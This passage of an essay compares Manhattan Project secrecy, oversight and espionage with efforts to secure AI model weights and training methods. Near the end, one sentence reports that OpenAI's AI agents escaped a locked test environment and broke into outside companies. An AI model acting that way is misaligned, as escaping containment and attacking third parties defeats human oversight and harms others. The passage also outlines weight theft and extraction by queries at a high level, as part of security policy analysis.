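A training method is an idea, and a researcher can explain it over dinner or take it to a new job. Locking up a computer does not prevent this, so the developer has to limit who learns the method. This is compartmentalisation in Groves's sense, and it is likely to annoy scientists for the same reasons. A stolen method is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief still needs chips, data and people with the practical skill to train a model, but it could improve every model the thief trains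 afterwards.

Leopold Aschenbrenner wants to protect both model weights and training methods. In *Situational Awareness* he argued that training methods were the more urgent problem in 2024, because researchers were already making the discoveries that later systems would depend on. He called for strict vetting of staff, work in secure rooms and rigid limits on who knew what. At RAND, Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues (2024) concentrated on the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways of attacking them and sets out five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. They recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access.

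Anthropic adopted measures of this kind in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, and Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights are a large file, this limit would slow a theft and give the company longer to notice it. Anthropic designed these protections mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, so they fell well short of what Aschenbrenner wanted.

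OpenAI came closer to Groves's rule. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that the company had restricted knowledge of some projects to staff inside an "information tent". Employees working on its o1 model had to check that a colleague was also in the tent before discussing the model in a shared office. This can limit what a careless or disloyal employee learns, but it does less to control people who already know the method. Scientists at Los Alamos lived behind a fence and could not travel freely, whereas an AI researcher can resign and join a competitor.

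## The case that secrecy removed the checks on power

The secrecy rules meant to stop Oak Ridge workers from passing information to spies also limited what senators could ask the Army. Wellerstein argues that officials intended this, and that it made the bomb project almost unaccountable to Congress, the public and most of its own scientists. Three of the project's scientists, Niels Bohr, Leo Szilard and James Franck, had a narrower complaint during the war. They already knew about the bomb, and they believed a few officials were deciding the future of atomic weapons without thinking enough about what would follow the first explosion.

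They accepted some secrecy but objected to how officials used it inside the government. Ord describes how Szilard had pressed Enrico Fermi and a French team in 1939 to keep quiet about chain reactions, and Franck accepted that the Army had to be strict.

### Hiding the money from Congress

Roosevelt paid for the early work from funds he could spend at his own discretion. In December 1942, when the project was about to become far more expensive, Vannevar Bush told him it would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" to defend a request for money before an appropriations committee. The War Department then drew on money Congress had voted to the Army Corps of Engineers, and on a budget heading called "Expediting Production", which the under secretary of war, Robert Patterson, supervised.

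By 1944 officials wanted more money than they could take from other budgets. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson reconstructs what they did next. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and Bush met the leaders of the House and the Senate and asked them to hide the money and discourage questions about it. General Marshall joined them for the House meeting. Congress approved $800 million under "expediting production", and only seven or eight of its 531 members knew what the money was for. Edmondson searched the floor debates and found nobody who had questioned the funding.

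These few legislators knew they were paying for a bomb, so Congress consented in a limited sense. But they were poorly placed to judge the request. Senator Elmer Thomas had never heard of fission before his briefing, and Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, had never heard of Bush. One senator got his invitation by telephone an hour beforehand, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going. Without staff or outside experts to consult, the legislators had to take the War Department's word that the plan was sound.

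Harry Truman, then a senator, chaired a committee that investigated waste in war spending, and in 1943 its staff asked about the plant at Hanford. *Stimson asks Truman not to inquire*, a post by the anonymous blogger stackja19451204 (2005), reproduces part of a transcript of Stimson's telephone call to Truman on 17 June. Stimson exaggerated considerably, claiming to be one of "two or three men in the whole world" who knew about the matter. Truman replied at once that Stimson "won't have to say another word to me". Less than two years later Truman was president, and Stimson had to explain the project to him.

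Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was harder to put off. He sat on the House subcommittee for military appropriations and paid for his own trips to look for waste at Army sites. Early in 1944 he insisted on seeing the project, but Patterson talked him out of it. A year later Engel wrote to Stimson and threatened to demand an investigation. *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) describes a visit that Patterson and Groves made to Engel and two friendlier congressmen on 24 February. Patterson told them that it was the Army's most secret and important project and that he did not know its nature himself. Two weeks earlier, he had told another subcommittee that the project had already spent $1.2 billion, and had declined to answer several of the subcommittee's questions.

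Engel's two colleagues suggested, as a compromise, that the Army show him roughly how much it had spent on land, roads, housing and industrial buildings. Patterson recommended this to Stimson, along with a visit by two senators and two congressmen of "outstanding discretion". Engel and a few others eventually toured Oak Ridge, after Roosevelt had died and Truman had approved the trip. Groves wrote that the visitors were so impressed they asked whether the site needed more money, though Edmondson warns against taking Groves's stories at face value.

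The compromise weakens the argument that any scrutiny would have revealed the bomb. An accountant could have checked whether the Army was overpaying for roads and houses without learning what the plants made. Patterson offered the figures only after Engel had threatened a public dispute, and by then most of the money had been spent.

### A very small group

Roosevelt also decided who could discuss policy. The Top Policy Group, which made the broad decisions, consisted of Bush, James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Stimson and Marshall, according to OSTI. Bush did not let Arthur Compton's review panel consider policy. According to Wellerstein, wartime policy on the bomb stayed with fewer than a dozen people, for simplicity as well as secrecy.

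No working nuclear physicist belonged to the group. A scientist at Chicago who feared a post-war arms race could tell his superiors and hope they passed on his concern, or try to reach the president through someone who knew him.

Niels Bohr was famous enough to take his case directly to American and British leaders. In 1944 he urged them to share the work openly with other countries, including the Soviet Union, because he thought this would prepare the way for international control of atomic energy. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, arranged for him to see Roosevelt. The physicist Nina Byers writes in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (2002) that Roosevelt listened sympathetically but Winston Churchill angrily rejected the idea. That September, the two leaders signed a note at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park recording that the proposal to inform the world "is not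 accepted". Albert Einstein suggested that he and Bohr write to leading scientists abroad, but Bohr refused because this would have broken the security rules.

Bohr put his case to both heads of government, but secrecy meant that their refusal ended the matter. Neither man had to defend that decision to a cabinet, a legislature or other scientists, and few people who might have taken up Bohr's case knew there was anything to argue about.

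The Chicago laboratory had largely finished its main work by 1944, so its scientists had more time to think about the future than those at Los Alamos. The Army ordered the younger scientists to meet only in twos and threes. They got round this by booking a small room with a large anteroom, where those supposedly waiting their turn could talk. John Simpson, one of the organisers, recalled that the younger scientists did not know Franck, Szilard and other senior colleagues were already discussing the same questions.

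In March 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt warning that an enemy could smuggle atomic bombs into American cities and set them off. Einstein wrote to ask Roosevelt to meet Szilard, but the president died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then tried to reach Truman but got an appointment with James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State. Byrnes thought the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage in Eastern Europe. He refused to pass the memorandum to Truman, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

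### The Interim Committee and the Franck report

Stimson set up the Interim Committee in May 1945 to advise on atomic energy during and after the war. Byers explains that it was called "interim" because Stimson had formed it without telling Congress. Its eight members included Stimson, Byrnes, Bush, Conant and Karl Compton, the president of MIT. A scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Compton's brother Arthur advised them. In the Nuclear Museum's view, the committee created the panel partly to calm discontented scientists. The four men could tell their staff that the committee existed and that the panel could speak freely to it.

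On 1 June the committee agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Historians whom Byers cites believe that Byrnes saw Truman later that day and that Truman decided then. Stimson's diary suggests that Truman had decided by 6 June.

Arthur Compton briefed his staff at Chicago on 2 June. Gosling says the briefing covered the committee's findings, but Byers doubts that Compton mentioned its advice to use the bomb immediately. The briefing prompted Franck, Szilard, Glenn Seaborg and four colleagues to write a report, which they finished on 11 June. The report treats the use of the bomb as an open question. This fits Byers's version, though the group might have written the same thing if they had known of the advice.

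In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that other countries already knew the basic science and would need only three or four years to overcome America's lead. Controlling uranium ore would not prevent this, they wrote, because the Soviet Union almost certainly had some. Nor would a larger stock of bombs make the country safe, since an enemy could strike first at its crowded cities. They saw an international agreement as the only real protection, and warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make other governments less willing to trust the United States.

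They therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. If Japan still fought on, the United States could use the bomb with the approval of those nations and of the American public, perhaps after an ultimatum. They argued that if no agreement would ever come, the United States should delay even a demonstration, because the arms race would start the morning after it and every month of delay would lengthen the American lead.

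They recognised a weakness in the second argument, which was that long concealment could make other countries more suspicious, and enough information might leak to start the race anyway. They also had no direct knowledge of the military situation in Japan or of its government's intentions, and said they did not claim to speak with authority on policy. They asked the highest political leaders to weigh the question as one of long-term national policy.

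Compton sent the report to Stimson on 12 June with a covering memorandum. In it he told Stimson that the scientific panel would report within days and that Franck's committee had left out two important considerations, one of which was the lives that using the bomb might save. Byers, who sympathises with Franck, reads the memorandum as an attempt to weaken the report's impact. Compton was certainly wrong to say that the committee had left out the lives saved, because the report says that "the saving of American lives" might be outweighed by the loss of trust abroad.

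The Science Panel (1945) replied on 16 June and recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it, a step towards what Bohr had wanted. But its members saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". According to Compton's later account, Lawrence was reluctant but gave way.

It is uncertain whether Stimson ever read the Franck report, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, describes him and his advisers as unpersuaded by it. The advisory panel did reject the report's main proposal, but we cannot be as sure of Stimson's view. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the report, later described a "soundproof wall" between the scientists and Washington. Army censors inked out one sentence in every copy of the report. They also replaced a plea not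 to leave the decision to "military tacticians alone" with a milder phrase.

Compton ran the laboratory, sat on the panel that judged his own staff's proposal, and wrote the note that introduced it to Stimson. He was entitled to say that he disagreed with the proposal, but no independent person checked whether he had described it fairly.

### Szilard's petition

Szilard next tried to put the scientists' objections before Truman in a petition. His first version, dated 3 July, had 59 signatures, but he replaced it with one that opposed using the bomb less strongly. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), completed on 17 July, accepted that atomic attacks might be an effective way of fighting. In it, Szilard asked Truman to rule out the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then,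 he wanted Truman to decide personally and to consider the moral responsibilities involved.

Seventy people at Chicago signed the petition, from the physicist Eugene Wigner to junior chemists and a technician, but only two of the seven members of Franck's committee did. Wigner took a version to Oak Ridge, where people signed it until the military stopped its circulation on the grounds that it implied the project had a usable weapon. Edward Teller considered circulating it at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer, who had advised the government on using the bomb a month earlier, persuaded him that scientists had no business applying political pressure.

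Compton also arranged a secret ballot. Daniels (1945) described the procedure to him in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*. Section chiefs showed a list of options to some of their staff, who each put a number in an envelope. The chiefs then returned the papers to be destroyed. About 150 people voted. The poll gave Compton a broader sample of opinion than the petition did, but the results went to him, and the voters could not publish them.

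Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Kenneth Nichols, the district engineer, who passed it to Groves. Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August, and an assistant there filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the attack on Hiroshima.

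The wartime papers settle some of the disagreements between accounts of the petition. One of the museum's pages, *Szilard Petition*, credits Szilard with seventy co-signers, but the document has sixty-nine names besides his. The petition is in the National Archives, in the file of two of Stimson's assistants, George Harrison and Harvey Bundy, and in the same folder as the Franck report. This location supports the story that the petition stopped in Stimson's office.

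Groves (1945) asked Churchill's science adviser about Szilard in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, while Szilard was still gathering signatures for his petition. The museum is also wrong to place Groves's search for evidence after the petition had failed. Groves never found enough to punish Szilard.

The other signers may have been less fortunate. Officials later drew up two lists that sorted them into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who runs a website of Szilard documents, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. The museum says few signers continued in weapons work, because many could not get clearance and others no longer wanted to do it. Retaliation is therefore plausible, but the lists alone do not show that anybody lost a job for signing.

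### Consent in wartime

Defenders of the arrangement can point out that Congress often accepts secrecy in a war. According to the political blog PostModernConservative, Philip Wallach ranks keeping the bomb secret among Congress's "finest moments" in *Why Congress* (2023). Elected leaders also made the main decisions. Roosevelt reserved the move to production for himself, and Truman had the final say on using the bomb. Germany would have learned from a public debate about Hanford in 1943 that the United States thought a bomb worth a huge investment.

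These are good reasons for hiding the project from the public and most of Congress, but not for keeping the petition from Truman. Its signers already knew about the bomb, and he could have read it in private without any enemy learning anything. Groves had a security argument against sending copies from site to site, but not against delivering one to the president.

It is harder to argue that the petition would have changed Truman's decision if he had read it. He had probably made up his mind six weeks before Szilard finished it, and the scientists were divided.

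The lack of debate probably did more harm to plans for the peace. Wellerstein argues that the Interim Committee gave only vague thought to how atomic weapons would affect international relations, so the United States ended the war with no coherent policy on them. Its leaders also assumed that there was a single atomic secret and that they could keep it for a long time, though Bohr and Franck had disputed both assumptions. Stalin might have rejected any agreement, but officials would have lost little by letting a few more people who already knew about the bomb spend time studying the idea.

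### The employees' letter of July 2026

Michael Posner's *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* compares today's AI researchers with Manhattan Project scientists who saw the danger and felt powerless to set limits. Today's researchers have at least been able to make their worries public. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir saved that day has 1,134 names (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The signatories worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026).

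A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. The signatories worried mainly that AI systems might soon design their successors faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals.

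The letter challenged authority much less than Szilard's petition did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that OpenAI responded that the world might one day need to pace AI development and that it hoped to help build the means to do so. The wartime equivalent would have been Oppenheimer and Compton signing the petition and sending it to the newspapers. The letter is therefore good evidence that the concern is widely shared inside the companies, but it does not show what happens when staff want something their employers oppose.

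A closer parallel came earlier in 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees publicly urged their companies not to loosen limits on military AI (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*). Like the Chicago scientists, they objected to a particular use of their work, and their employers were negotiating with the department at the time.

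The first page of the Franck report carried a warning under the Espionage Act, and the scientists who wrote it could discuss it only with people the Army had cleared. AI employees today can write to Congress, talk to journalists about matters that aren't confidential, and find colleagues at rival companies who agree with them, all of which would have put Szilard's colleagues at risk of prosecution. But 267 of the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" at its launch, almost a quarter, did so anonymously. Some of them presumably feared for their careers, even though their executives supported the letter.

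California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, which leaves out many of the researchers who build the models. It also does not protect an employee who takes confidential evidence to a newspaper.

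## Did secrecy keep the bomb from rivals?

Keeping Congress and most of the scientists uninformed would be easier to excuse if it had also kept the bomb from other governments. Germany and Japan seem to have learned almost nothing useful about the American project, but the Soviet Union, an ally, had a detailed design of the plutonium bomb within about three months of the first test. However, a country can fail to build a bomb for reasons unrelated to secrecy, or succeed without spies.

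### The physicists' own censorship

Physicists tried to keep fission research secret long before the Army was involved. In February 1939 Leo Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team studying fission in Paris, to warn that a chain reaction might make bombs possible. Szilard promised to cable if physicists in New York agreed to stop publishing. When he put the idea to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs what happened next from letters and interviews.

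In mid-March Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues found that each fission released about two neutrons. Fermi wanted to publish, but he accepted the majority's view and asked *Physical Review* to hold the work back. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of one of Joliot's collaborators, cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit, but the editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share manuscripts privately.

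Szilard's plan needed everybody's agreement. Leading British physicists and a group in Washington promised their support, but Joliot refused, which ended the plan. He believed in open science, doubted that everybody would keep to the agreement, and needed to publish first to raise money for work on nuclear power. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made his team's discovery, so the secret seemed to be out. On 22 April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and physicists in Germany and Britain alerted their governments.

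After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. Szilard asked the government's Uranium Committee to organise censorship and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications. At a committee meeting in April 1940, an admiral replied that the physicists could censor themselves.

Physicists in the United States had already begun withholding results. Szilard had held back his own paper on reactor design. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had measured how many neutrons carbon absorbed and found that graphite could work as a moderator. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard proposed keeping the figure secret, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him to withhold it. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that reactors could make a new fissionable element, now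 called plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication.

On 15 June, however, the *Physical Review* printed a paper by two Berkeley scientists on neptunium, the element that forms between uranium and plutonium. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just begun asking editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything American journals published on the subject. The details of plutonium's discovery were not published until after the war (Inference, 2021).

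### What Germany and Japan missed

Weart thinks the course of the war might conceivably have changed if Fermi and Anderson had published their figure for how readily carbon captures neutrons. They put this capture cross-section at 3.0 millibarns. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg arrived at 7.5, give or take one, and another German physicist had calculated that a chain reaction needed a figure no higher than 7.8. Bothe decided that graphite was unsuitable, and the Germans concentrated on heavy water, which was extremely scarce.

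Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, argue that Bothe's mistake made little difference. Bothe measured L, the typical distance neutrons spread through graphite before something captured them, and calculated the capture cross-section as

σ(capture) = 1 / (3 × N² × σ(scattering) × L²)

where N is the number of atoms in a given volume. He and Fermi both took a scattering figure of about 4 barns from earlier measurements. The modern value is 4.93, so their formula gave capture figures about a fifth too high. Correcting this lowers Bothe's result for his graphite from 9.2 to 7.7 millibarns. Pure carbon has a value of about 3.2, so his sample really did absorb far too many neutrons, mainly because it contained boron. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor research, also mentions the suspicion that his graphite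 was impure.

Park and colleagues calculate that the German graphite had impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron. The graphite American manufacturers made for Fermi's successful pile had 1.4 parts per million. The Americans had found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, while Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and badly needed its other coke for steel. By February 1942 the German Army knew that boron had contaminated Bothe's sample but still thought that making purer graphite was practically impossible.

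With Fermi's figure, the Germans might therefore have looked for boron sooner, but they would still have needed hundreds of tons of clean graphite. The figure may not even have been secret. According to Ord, who gives no reference, Soviet physicists published good measurements of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and nobody in Germany seems to have noticed. Weart writes that Soviet scientists did not at first seriously consider carbon. This is compatible with Ord's account, because Ord thinks they measured graphite correctly but assumed that it had to be mixed evenly with the uranium. An even mixture works only with enriched uranium.

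Withholding Turner's paper gained even less time. By Ord's dates, German scientists worked out for themselves in July 1940 that a reactor could make plutonium, less than two months after Turner wrote to Szilard. The neptunium paper had appeared a few weeks earlier and might have helped them, though Ord thinks the countries that could have used it overlooked it. The Germans could not make any plutonium to study because they lacked a strong enough neutron source.

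Japan had very little uranium, which explains its lack of progress better than anything the Americans withheld.

Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts at secrecy for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's summary of her findings, *New report* (2015), his secrecy probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have mattered much, since Germany fell behind for unrelated reasons. Szilard's decision still looks sensible, because in 1940 he could not have known how impure German graphite was, and withholding a few papers did little harm.

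Secrecy may have affected the Americans more than their rivals. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian describes how secrecy gradually changed from physicists' self-censorship to review by journals, then civilian government secrecy, and finally the Army's rules. The people who started it expected it to be temporary.

### What the Soviet spies passed

Soviet agents obtained around 10,000 pages of material on the bomb. The table follows Ord's account of five of the spies. Some of the dates may be when the information reached Soviet scientists, rather than when the spy handed it over.

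| Spy | Position | What he passed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Private secretary to a British minister | A summary of the MAUD report, the British study that found a bomb feasible | September 1941 |
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in the British programme, at Los Alamos from August 1944 | British atomic secrets, then a very detailed design of the implosion bomb | From Britain during the war; the design by October 1945 |
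| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | A description of the implosion bomb and ways of purifying plutonium | October 1944 |
| David Greenglass | Machinist at Los Alamos | Details of the explosive lenses and of the initiator, which starts the chain reaction | September 1945 |
| George Koval | Radiation officer at Oak Ridge | Details of initiators, and possibly more | Probably 1945 |

Cairncross's summary reached Moscow at about the same time as American scientists learned of the British findings. In March 1943 Soviet scientists learned that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium for a bomb. Ord thinks Fuchs was probably the source, but marks this as uncertain. This information corrected their mistake about even mixtures of uranium and moderator, and they soon worked out the right arrangement, with lumps of uranium spaced through the moderator.

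Compartmentalisation limited what Greenglass could give away, because he knew mostly about the parts he helped make, but it did little to limit Fuchs and Hall. Getting the design from two people also helped the Soviets judge whether it was genuine.

Ord's list of spies also includes "Perseus", an unidentified physicist who supposedly passed on 237 summaries of secret papers in the spring of 1943. Historians now reject this story. Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes write in *Project SOLO and Seborers* that "There was no Perseus". Soviet intelligence invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive and had not been publicly exposed. The deception came to light when the American government released decrypted Soviet cables in 1995.

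Rejecting Perseus leaves open whether the summaries were real and who sent them. Hall could not have sent them, because he had not yet joined Los Alamos. Klehr and Haynes identified another spy at the laboratory, Oscar Seborer, a young soldier and technician. Historians can only infer from his job what he might have passed on.

### How much time did spying save?

Ord reports the usual estimate that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes puts it at two years, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943. They would otherwise have had to wait another 29 months, until the Army published the Smyth Report, its public account of the project, in August 1945.

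However, the Soviet programme could not do much with the information in 1943. It was still tiny and had only a couple of tonnes of uranium, while a graphite reactor needed around fifty. At the end of the war, Soviet forces seized uranium in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, who led the programme, thought this had brought its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. If he was right, the programme had to wait for uranium during much of the time that Rhodes counts as saved.

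Secrecy inside the Soviet programme also made the stolen information harder to use. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where it came from. The historian David Holloway, quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), says that Kurchatov suggested promising ideas in meetings and seminars, and that the physicists then did their own research on them. Soviet leaders knew a good deal about the American project but felt no urgency about their own until the war was nearly over.

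The Soviets later copied the stolen design of the implosion bomb for their first test, in 1949, and so avoided much of the trial and error that had occupied Los Alamos for a year. But they also had to build reactors and extract plutonium, and their own physicists could have worked on implosion in the meantime. The stolen design brought the test forward only if everything else would have been ready before they had a working design of their own.

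Some American physicists predicted in 1946 that the Soviet Union would need about five years to build a bomb, as Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes. In 1948 Arthur Compton said it would take at least four more years. The Soviets beat both forecasts by two or three years. Espionage may account for part of that difference, but the forecasters may simply have underestimated Soviet industry.

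British scientists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union. Knowing how to build a bomb was evidently not enough to build one quickly. Given this and the shortage of uranium, the estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union about one year is easier to defend than an estimate of two.

### What the leak investigations missed

FAS reports that the project's security staff carried out more than 1,500 leak investigations, handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage and corrected more than 1,200 breaches of the rules for handling secret papers. Ord estimates that about half a million people worked on the project at some point. That is roughly one leak investigation for every 330 workers, which does not suggest that they talked constantly.

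But agents could investigate only the leaks they heard about. They were more likely to hear about a clergyman who mentioned uranium in a sermon than a physicist who handed papers to a courier. A larger number of cases might mean more leaks, or just more agents looking for them. A harmless remark also adds as much to the total as a leaked weapon design, so the total is a poor measure of how much secret information other countries obtained.

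The security services detected some of the espionage. The FBI and Army intelligence identified Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project, as a Soviet source and watched his handler, as Klehr and Haynes describe in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*. Neither agency found any of the spies at Los Alamos during the war, which left the laboratory's secrets exposed.

### What the silence revealed

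Hiding research can alert rivals to it. Ord writes that in 1940 Soviet scientists noticed the names of prominent American physicists and chemists disappearing from the journals, and concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb. The date seems early, because Breit's committee started only that summer and the American government had not yet decided to build a bomb. At that stage the silence showed only that Americans thought the subject was sensitive. Journals could hardly have hidden the silence without printing convincing papers under the missing scientists' names.

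The Army revealed much more on 12 August 1945, when it released the Smyth Report. Leslie Groves commissioned the report because thousands of people who knew something about the bomb would soon leave for other jobs. He could not keep all of them quiet, so he used the report to specify what they were free to discuss and what could still get them prosecuted. It explained how the project had enriched uranium, built reactors and made plutonium, but did not mention implosion.

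The first edition contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, the problem that had shut down the first Hanford reactor. Officials had meant to withhold this information, so they removed the sentence from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence, noticed the omission and realised that the problem was important. The sentence might have attracted less attention if officials had left it in.

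Ord thinks the report was otherwise of little use to the Soviets, because their spies had already told them most of what was in it. He may underrate the advantage of having a published book that Kurchatov could give to engineers, since he had to hide the stolen papers from most of his staff. American physicists also learned more from the report than the Army had intended. In late 1945 nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania held seminars to work out what it omitted, using the report as a starting point. They compiled their notes into a volume for publication (Physics Today, 2012).

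In September 1945, Vannevar Bush argued to President Truman that the United States could share scientific knowledge without giving the bomb away, because the secret lay mainly in "the details of construction" and in manufacturing. According to Ord's dates, Greenglass passed details of the bomb's construction to the Soviets that same month.

The most valuable information was that a bomb would work. Before 1945 a government might have spent a fortune on one and ended up with nothing. Hiroshima removed that risk, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately afterwards. No security system could have hidden the fact that the bomb worked once the United States had used it.

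### How long does a lead last?

The first five nuclear powers developed the main weapons at very different speeds. These are Ord's dates:

| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1968 (bought from the United States) | 1985 | 1971 |

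The Soviet fusion test of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, so 1955 may be a fairer date for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb. Even with the later date, the American lead fell from four years with the atomic bomb to at most three with the hydrogen bomb, and to one with long-range missiles.

Drawing on the case of the spies, Ord thinks that even if an AI developer were as secure as Los Alamos, its key ideas would reach competitors roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. He therefore argues that safety research has to proceed alongside the rest of the work. If a developer built powerful AI first and left making it safe until just before it reached human-level generality, as some people have suggested, he thinks competitors would be so close behind that the developer would have almost no time to do so.

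Ord's range fits the wartime cases. The MAUD report reached Moscow in about two months, and news of plutonium arrived there about two years after its discovery at Berkeley. But both secrets leaked to the country that was best at spying. Ord accepts that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, including large networks of agents and many Western sympathisers, but he still expects spying to work well in future.

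An idea can also leak years before a competitor can use it. The Soviets had the bomb's design in 1945 but did not have a bomb until 1949, because they first had to build an industry to produce it. Somebody who steals an AI model's weights, however, needs enough computers to run the model but does not have to train it. A developer could therefore lose its whole lead in one theft, which could not have happened to the Manhattan Project.

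Meta tried to restrict the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, but somebody posted them online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing them. Many outsiders had legitimate copies, so the leak is weak evidence of how long a closely guarded model would stay secret.

Competitors can also learn from a model without breaking in. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. Tschirhart and Stockton (2025), in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, describe this as a partial reconstruction of the weights, though it copies some of the model's behaviour instead. Researchers have also extracted parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study of model security, told Tschirhart and Stockton that nobody yet has a reliable way to connect a model to the internet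 while preventing such attacks.

Training methods have spread quickly too. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the details of its training secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had similar results on many tests, and published its weights and an account of its method. OpenAI's release had shown that the approach worked, much as Hiroshima had for the bomb, so DeepSeek could benefit from o1 without stealing OpenAI's method.

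The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anybody can download, gives a rough measure of how fast such advances spread. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2024 that the lag was about a year. In October 2025 it put the average at about three months. The two estimates used different methods, and both are now at least a year old. Test scores can also make a model look closer to the leader than it is in practical work.

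The lag does not show how much of the catching up was due to leaks, because developers also hire one another's staff, read published papers and make the same discoveries independently. But Ord's argument doesn't depend on leaks. If competitors catch up within a year, a developer that starts its safety research only after building a dangerous system will have at most a year to finish that research before others have such a system too.

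## Did dividing up knowledge slow the work?

On 10 December 1945 Leo Szilard told a Senate committee that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. According to Leviero's *New York Times* report, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, he called it "the cause for our failure to realize" that the United States could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. If American scientists had reached that conclusion in the autumn of 1940, Szilard said, "we most likely would have had bombs ready before the invasion of Europe". The Associated Press quoted his estimate of the date as "about the spring of 1944 according to my best guess".

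The civilian NDRC was running uranium research in the autumn of 1940, and it imposed the restrictions Szilard was complaining about. The AP was wrong to blame the Army in its headline, because the Army had nothing to do with the research then.

Szilard was not a neutral witness. Groves had kept him under surveillance and in June 1943 refused to stop "despite the barrenness of the results", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*. The senators were also deciding who should control atomic energy in peacetime, and their chairman suggested that Groves might like to reply. But Szilard had written down the same complaint almost two years before the hearing, while the bomb was still unfinished.

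### The losses Szilard listed

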